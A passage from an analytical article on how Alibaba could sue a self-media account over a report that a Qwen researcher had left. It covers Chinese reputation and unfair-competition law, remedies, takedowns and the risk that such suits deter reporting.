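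The three cases may also be a poor sample. Alibaba may have issued other denials that few newsrooms covered, including some about the recent stories that Qwen mentioned in November but did not identify. It can also choose which rumours to answer. If it denies the false ones and ignores those it knows to be true, its denials will look very reliable, but readers will learn nothing from the many stories it never mentions.

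Alibaba did not initially deny the exits of Lin or Chen, both of which were real. It confirmed Lin's resignation within two days and itself announced Chen's removal from DingTalk. This is modest evidence in favour of the November denial. But both exits would have been almost impossible to hide, since Lin had posted about his own and Alibaba had to present a new head of DingTalk to customers and staff. A departure by Zhou Hao would have been easier to keep quiet.

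The November denial was the only one in which Alibaba named a publisher and threatened to sue. Alibaba may have been surer of its facts, or it may have lost patience after several such stories. The simplest explanation is that it had an obvious target. The June rumour had spread through many posts before the press picked it up, while the November claim came from one account's article. The earlier cases can't show whether Alibaba carries out such threats, because it made none. As of 6 December, no lawsuit over those rumours was publicly known.

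Even the June denial was not confirmed until Zhou Jingren appeared in Shanghai 88 days later. Ten days after the denial, the DoNews commentary was still asking whether Alibaba needed him. By comparison, the denial about Zhou Hao was nine days old on 6 December.

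## What would Alibaba have to prove in a Chinese court?

Alibaba would have to prove that the November article was false, that it lowered the company's public standing and that the publisher was at fault. If Zhou Hao still worked there on 27 November, Alibaba should be able to prove falsity easily from its employment records. It would be much harder to show that the article lowered anyone's standing, because changing jobs is common and not disgraceful.

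Qwen's statement, as 东方财富网 printed it, threatened a lawsuit without naming a law. The two likely grounds are infringement of the right of reputation under China's Civil Code and commercial disparagement under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. They overlap, and courts and scholars still disagree about how to tell them apart, according to 劉斌斌's *中国における「商業信用毀損」行為の司法認定* (2025).

### The right of reputation

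Article 1024 of the Civil Code forbids anyone to harm another's reputation by insult, defamation or similar means. In China Justice Observer's translation, *Civil Code of China* (2020), it defines reputation as society's view of a person's moral character, prestige, talent and credit. Companies also have a right to reputation. *How to protect the corporate reputation in current information age* (2025), a guide by the law firm Rödl, explains that Chinese courts see a company's reputation as closely linked to its property, so commercial harm matters more than hurt feelings.

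Article 1165 of China's Civil Code, in the book on tort liability, makes people liable for damage they cause through their own fault (China Justice Observer has the text). Courts divide a reputation claim into four elements: an unlawful act, harm to the claimant's reputation, a causal link between the two, and fault (listed in an appeal judgment in the legal database Delilegal).

That judgment also suggests that some of the burden of proof falls on the speaker. A shareholder in one property company had criticised a shareholder in another during a media interview, and later defended the remarks as factual. The court held the speaker liable, partly for not producing enough evidence that the remarks were true. A court that took the same approach to the November article would expect the account's operator to show some basis for the claim.

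Alibaba could rebut the claim that Zhou had left with his employment contract, payroll and social insurance records, or his testimony. The account's best defence would be that Zhou had already resigned or moved to another job inside Alibaba, which could make the article roughly right.

Alibaba would also need a reliable copy of the article. Rödl recommends saving web pages and posts in a form that courts accept, for example by having a notary record them. If Alibaba's lawyers did this on 27 November, it doesn't matter whether the article is still online. Alibaba would then have to find out who runs the account, which a court can order the platform to disclose.

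### Does a departure lower a company's standing?

The closest precedent is a case about layoffs. It is one of six cases on company reputation that the Supreme People's Court published as models in February 2025. Model cases do not bind other courts, but they show judges what the top court approves of.

*最高人民法院发布企业名誉权司法保护典型案例* (钱, 2025) reports that a media company asked a drinks company whether it was cutting jobs and was told "not for now" (暂时没有). The media company then published an article on several platforms, with a title that included "exclusive" and the claim that the drinks company was rumoured to be laying off 20 percent of its staff. Nearly half the text was about layoffs and business difficulties, and several other outlets reposted it. The court ordered the media company to apologise and pay damages.

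The court's reasoning would help Alibaba. The court found that reports about a company's staffing and business often change what the public thinks of the company and its brand, and a report that a senior researcher has left is about staffing. Using the word "rumoured" did not protect the media company, and the title of the November article had no such qualifier.

But the claim about the drinks company was much more damaging, because a company that cuts a fifth of its staff looks short of money. Losing a manager may only leave a vacancy to fill. If a newspaper falsely reports that a football club's goalkeeper has left, supporters may expect the team to lose more matches, but few will think the club is dishonest or badly run.

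Alibaba could reply that reputation under Article 1024 includes talent, and that people who expect worse models from Qwen think less of its abilities. It could add that readers who remembered the March departures would take another as a sign that the team was breaking up. The account could answer that the real departures had already given readers that impression, so Alibaba can't blame the November article for it.

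The article's missing text could decide this. If the article reported only that Zhou had left, the harm is slight. If it also said he had quarrelled with his managers, or that a training run had failed, Alibaba would have a much stronger case, provided those claims were false too. On the title alone, a court could rule for either side. The drinks case makes a finding of harm more likely than the wording of Article 1024 suggests, but a court that found harm could still award very little money.

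### Did the publisher check its facts?

Article 1025 protects people who report news in the public interest, even when the report harms someone's reputation. They lose this protection if they fabricate or distort facts, use insulting language, or fail to reasonably check seriously inaccurate information from others.

The protection is not limited to licensed news organisations, so a self-media account can try to rely on it. The account would first have to persuade the court that Zhou's job was a matter of public interest. That is a reasonable argument, because the job involves running post-training for models that developers around the world use, and Alibaba is a listed company.

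Qwen accused the account of inventing facts, but Alibaba could win without proving that. The account could lose its protection if a tip was badly wrong and the author hadn't made reasonable checks, even if the author honestly believed it. Alibaba would probably find this easier to prove, because it wouldn't have to show what the author believed.

Article 1026 lists six factors for deciding whether a publisher checked enough:

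| Factor | How it might apply to the November article |
|---|---|
| Credibility of the source | Unknown. A colleague with direct knowledge would help the account, while an anonymous post would not. |
| Necessary investigation of content that is clearly likely to cause a dispute | Alibaba had denied a similar story in June, so the author could expect a dispute. No outlet reported that the account had contacted Alibaba or Zhou. |
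| Timeliness | Readers would have lost little if the author had waited a day. |
| Connection with public order and good morals | Slight. |
| Likelihood of harm to the person's reputation | Modest, unless the text went further than the title. |
| Ability to check, and the cost of checking | One person may have few contacts at Alibaba, but a message to its press office costs almost nothing. |

A court would also want to know whom the author had called and what they said. The wrong character in Zhou's name would be some evidence of carelessness.

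Article 998 also requires courts to consider the occupations of both sides, the degree of fault, and how far the statement spread. In another of the 2025 model cases, which Rödl summarises, the court held a professional car reviewer to a higher standard of care than an ordinary consumer. An account that regularly reports on technology companies could face a similar standard, while a reader who repeated the story to friends probably would not.

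The drinks case shows that contacting the subject may not protect a publisher. The media company had done so, but it published a story that the answer did not support. An author who receives a denial therefore needs better evidence than before, or at least has to report the denial prominently. The Supreme People's Court said that commercial online media have a duty to investigate and verify events before reporting them.

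### Who could sue, and for how much?

If Alibaba sued, the claimant would be one of its registered companies. That company would need to show that readers associate Qwen with it, which should be easy.

Alibaba could also argue that a statement about one person can injure a business, citing a model case in which a court found that derogatory remarks about a company's founder had harmed the company's own reputation. But the public associates a founder with a company much more closely than it does a manager who joined in January, and it is a stretch to call a report that someone has left derogatory.

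Zhou could sue separately, and the wrong character would probably not prevent it, because the title also gave his post. But he would struggle to show harm, since researchers often change companies. He would have a better claim if the article had said that Alibaba dismissed him or that he broke a contract. Zhou could not object merely because the account used his name without permission, since Article 999 allows reporters to make reasonable use of names in the public interest.

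Under Article 1182, a court bases damages on what the victim lost or what the publisher gained. Alibaba would have trouble proving either. Its shares rose on the day of the article, in a strong market. If a customer delayed a contract or a job candidate withdrew, Alibaba would have to show that the article was the reason. The publisher's gain may be only the advertising income from one article. View counts, likes and comments could help show how far the story spread, and Liu Yan, a lawyer quoted by 钱, advises companies to save them.

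If neither figure is clear and the parties can't agree on a sum, the court sets one according to the circumstances. The Supreme People's Court's rules on online infringement cap this award at 500,000 yuan and let a claimant recover reasonable costs such as lawyers' fees. Zhou, but not Alibaba, could also seek compensation for serious emotional distress, because Article 1183 allows it only for people.

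Alibaba may care more about an apology than about money. Under Article 995 it can ask the court to make the publisher stop, undo the effects, restore its reputation and apologise. Article 1000 requires these remedies to match how the publisher caused the harm and how far it spread, so an account that posted one article might have to post one apology in the same place. If the publisher refuses, the court can publish the judgment and charge the publisher the cost.

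Article 1028 offers a quicker option by letting victims ask a media outlet directly to correct or delete an inaccurate report, but only if the report also harms their reputation. If a court decided that the report of Zhou's departure did not harm Alibaba's reputation, Alibaba would have no right to a correction under this article, even if the report was plainly wrong.

Alibaba had no legal reason to hurry. Claims for an apology or for restoring a reputation have no time limit, and the usual limit for damages claims is three years.

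### Commercial disparagement

A change in competition law has made it easier for companies to sue accounts like this one. Article 11 of the old Anti-Unfair Competition Law prohibited businesses from spreading false or misleading information that harmed a competitor's reputation. The revised law, in force since 15 October 2025, moves this rule to Article 12 and replaces "competitors" with "other business operators" (其他经营者). *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) prints the two versions side by side.

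Under the old wording, a technology news account could have argued that it was not Alibaba's competitor because it doesn't sell language models. 劉斌斌 says courts disagreed over whether the two sides had to be competitors. The question came up often because many disputes began online. 劉斌斌 cites a study from the Hangzhou Internet Court, in which 58 percent of disparagement cases involved social platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin.

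The publisher still has to be a business operator, which Article 2 defines as a person or organisation that produces or trades in goods or provides services. An account that sells advertising or sponsored articles probably qualifies, but someone who writes as a hobby may not. Article 2 also describes unfair competition as business conduct that disrupts the order of competition. The account could therefore argue that reporting a job change has nothing to do with competition, even though Article 12 defines the victim broadly.

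Article 12 covers misleading information as well as false information. This would help Alibaba if Zhou had only moved to another post within the company, because most readers would have understood the title to mean that he had left Alibaba. But the rule is narrower than the Civil Code because it protects only a company's business credit and the reputation of its products, and a customer can learn very little about how well Qwen4-Max works from Zhou's job status.

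Alibaba might also find it harder to get money this way. Article 22 bases damages on the victim's loss or the offender's profit, plus the reasonable cost of stopping the offence. When neither amount is clear, the court can award up to 5 million yuan, but only for violations of Article 7, on passing off one's goods or business as someone else's, or Article 10, on trade secrets. This provision does not mention disparagement, so Alibaba would have more reason to collect proof of its losses than under the Civil Code.

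The revised Article 12 also applies to businesses that direct others to spread false information. If a rival had paid for the November article, Alibaba could pursue the rival as well as the account. There is no public evidence that a rival did, and Qwen did not claim it.

Alibaba could report the account to the market regulator instead of suing, or do both. Under Article 28, the regulator can fine a business between 100,000 and 1 million yuan for disparagement, and up to 5 million in serious cases. The old maximums were 500,000 and 3 million. Article 32 rules out a fine if the offence was minor, it did no harm and the business corrected it promptly, so an account that deleted its article within hours would have a good argument for leniency.

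### What have other companies won?

Carmakers have brought many of the best-known recent cases. The table includes the drinks case for comparison:

| Company or product | What the publisher claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BYD | Claims about repairs to its batteries, motors and electronic controls | About $293,000 and an apology |
| BYD | Claims about the fuel use of its Denza B5 | 2.01 million yuan |
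| Xiaomi | False and disparaging claims | 5 million yuan and an apology |
| Zunjie S800, a car | Exaggerated and invented claims | 300,000 yuan and an apology |
| Drinks company | Layoffs of 20 percent | Damages and an apology |

BYD won the case over repairs against the blogger "Long Ge Talks EVs", according to the Miami Herald's *BYD Just Won a $293,000 Defamation Case Against an EV Blogger* (2026). The blogger admitted in an apology video that no verified technical evidence supported the claims. A higher court had upheld the award by May 2026.

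Guessing Headlights' *BYD Wins Big in Court After Influencer’s Denza B5 Fuel Economy Claim* reports a court's 22 January ruling on fuel use, which followed months of litigation. BYD had asked for 5 million yuan and received about 40 percent of that. The two articles may describe the same dispute, since 2.01 million yuan was worth about $290,000 and the second ruling upheld an earlier one. If so, the appeal took less than four months. But the articles describe different statements, so BYD may have won two cases with similar awards.

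Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Xiaomi won 5 million yuan from AutoReport Auto Industry & Economics, a self-media account, and that there was a smaller award over the Zunjie S800. *BYD, GWM & XPeng Wins Court Battle Versus Online ‘Creators’ In China* (Azmi, 2025) cites a report by the state broadcaster CCTV on further final rulings in favor of BYD, Great Wall Motor and XPeng. One of those cases involved content made with AI.

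These sums are a poor guide to what Alibaba could win. A driver who believes that a car uses too much fuel may buy another one, so the carmaker can easily link the statement to lost sales. A company seems less likely to cancel its Qwen subscription because someone on the team had changed jobs. The awards of 2.01 million and 5 million yuan also exceed the 500,000-yuan limit for cases where loss and profit are unclear, so the courts presumably had evidence of greater harm or used another legal basis.

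The cases also can't show how often companies win. Businesses announce their victories, and the Supreme People's Court chooses its model cases for what they teach. A fair estimate would require a sample drawn from all such lawsuits, including those that companies lost or dropped.

Chinese courts normally have six months to decide an ordinary civil case and three months for an appeal, though they can extend both. If a court accepted a case from Alibaba in December 2026, a first judgment could come by about June 2027 and a final one that autumn.

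### Getting the article removed

Alibaba could probably have the article taken down much sooner than it could get a judgment. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, it can notify the platform that hosts the article, giving its real identity and preliminary evidence that the article is unlawful. The platform must forward the notice to the author and promptly take suitable measures, such as deleting or blocking the article. If the platform doesn't, it shares liability for any additional harm.

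The author can object under Article 1196 by sending the platform a statement with their real name and preliminary evidence. The platform forwards the statement to the company and tells it that it can complain to the authorities or sue. If the company does neither within a reasonable time, the platform must lift the restriction. An author whose only evidence is a conversation with someone at Alibaba may be unable to submit it without exposing that person, and so may not object even if the article is true.

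Platforms also have more reason to remove an article than to keep it. They can become liable if they ignore a valid notice, but they lose almost nothing by deleting one article. Article 1195 gives authors some protection by making a company liable for the damage its wrongful notice causes. If Zhou had left, Alibaba would risk such a claim by demanding removal, but an author who had lost a few hundred yuan in advertising income might not think it worth suing.

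Under Article 997, a company can ask a court for an urgent order before any trial if it has evidence that someone is harming its rights or is about to, and that the damage would be irreparable without quick action. Xiaomi obtained an order for the immediate deletion of articles and videos. *最高法发布人民法院依法保护民营企业产权和企业家权益典型案例* (2023), on the Dongguan city government's website, reports the case, which the Supreme People's Court publicised in July 2023. Alibaba would have a weaker argument for urgency, because news outlets carried its denial widely on the same afternoon and the remaining damage would be hard to call irreparable.

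The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can pressure accounts through the platforms. Its July 2023 notice on self-media requires platforms to make accounts responsible for the truth of what they publish. Accounts must also give their sources when they write about current affairs, public policy or events in society. It is debatable whether a researcher's job change belongs in any of these categories. Platforms can restrict an account that breaks the rules, stop it from earning money or close it.

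The regulator also runs campaigns against particular kinds of content. It launched two in 2025 in response to accounts that used car reviews to attack manufacturers, including Xiaomi, BYD and NIO, according to Internet Info Agency. During a campaign, a platform may respond faster to a company's complaint because it has to show the regulator results. Qwen's statement did not mention a complaint to the regulator.

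Companies can also go to the police. In December 2025 a blogger wrote on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, that a tea chain's high-caffeine drinks were close to being "quasi-drugs". Shanghai police treated the post as an online rumour about a business, according to 环球网's *一句不实言论让茶饮企业深陷舆论风暴* (2026). Chinese criminal law makes it an offence to damage a business's credit or the reputation of its products. Liu, the lawyer quoted by 钱, associates the offence with cases that do serious harm to society, and a single article about one employee's departure would be unlikely to qualify.

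### Do these cases deter accurate reporting?

Critics worry that companies use these powers against people who have done nothing wrong. BYD announced in June 2025 that it had sued 37 influencers and was monitoring another 126 accounts, the Miami Herald reports. It also has a standing offer of up to 5 million yuan for information about organised attacks, according to Gasgoo's *Li Yunfei*. Anyone who runs one of the 126 accounts has a reason to be careful about everything they write on BYD, even if it is true. James Martin, a British car reviewer, made a video about the campaign with a title that urged viewers to watch before the lawyers arrived.

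Tesla has sued critics and customers in China, and its ties to the government can help it win these cases, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Tesla is suing critics and customers in China alike*. When the Supreme People's Court released its six model cases, it said that people who maliciously spread false information about companies deserved severe punishment, according to Cao (2025) in *Top court steps up protection of firms' reputation rights*.

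Accurate authors may stay silent too. Suppose an article would earn 2,000 yuan, and losing a lawsuit would cost 300,000, the amount in the Zunjie case. If the author sees even a 1 percent chance of losing, the average cost of publishing is 3,000 yuan, more than the article would earn. A newspaper with its own lawyers can accept that risk for an important story, but an individual author may not be able to.

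A call to the company might reduce the risk to 0.2 percent. The average cost would then be 600 yuan, and the author could publish at a profit. Defenders of the law want this result because it rewards authors for checking. Articles 1025 and 1026 require only reasonable checks and take their cost into account, so an author who has made them can be wrong without being liable.

In *不同权利平衡的总结和创新* (2021), the media-law scholar Wei Yongzheng welcomed these articles as a balance between reporting and personal rights that had grown out of more than thirty years of court cases. He added that the law's authority would depend on how it was applied. Li Yunfei, who runs branding and public relations at BYD, makes a similar distinction in the company's defence, saying that it accepts criticism and media oversight but does not tolerate fabrication.

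The protection is less certain in practice, because authors can't easily predict what a court will consider reasonable. *The Identification of Reasonable Verification Obligations and Its Revelation in the News Report*, a study of judgments since the code took effect, found that journalists were still working out what the duty requires. Confidential sources are a particular problem because the source's credibility is one of the six factors, and an author who has promised not to name a source may be unable to show how credible it was. Neither article makes an exception for such promises.

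The lawsuits show that companies are willing to sue, and Martin's title shows that at least one reviewer noticed, but none of this measures how many true stories authors have dropped, because unpublished stories leave no record. Researchers could ask authors in confidence what they decided not to write, or compare how often accounts reported on BYD before and after June 2025.

The November article is a weak example for the critics, because nobody has reported any sign that the account checked its claim. Qwen's wider threat against unnamed "relevant parties" is a better example. A reporter with a well-sourced story about a real departure from Qwen could not tell from that threat whether Alibaba would sue, and would know that defending even a true story takes months and costs money.
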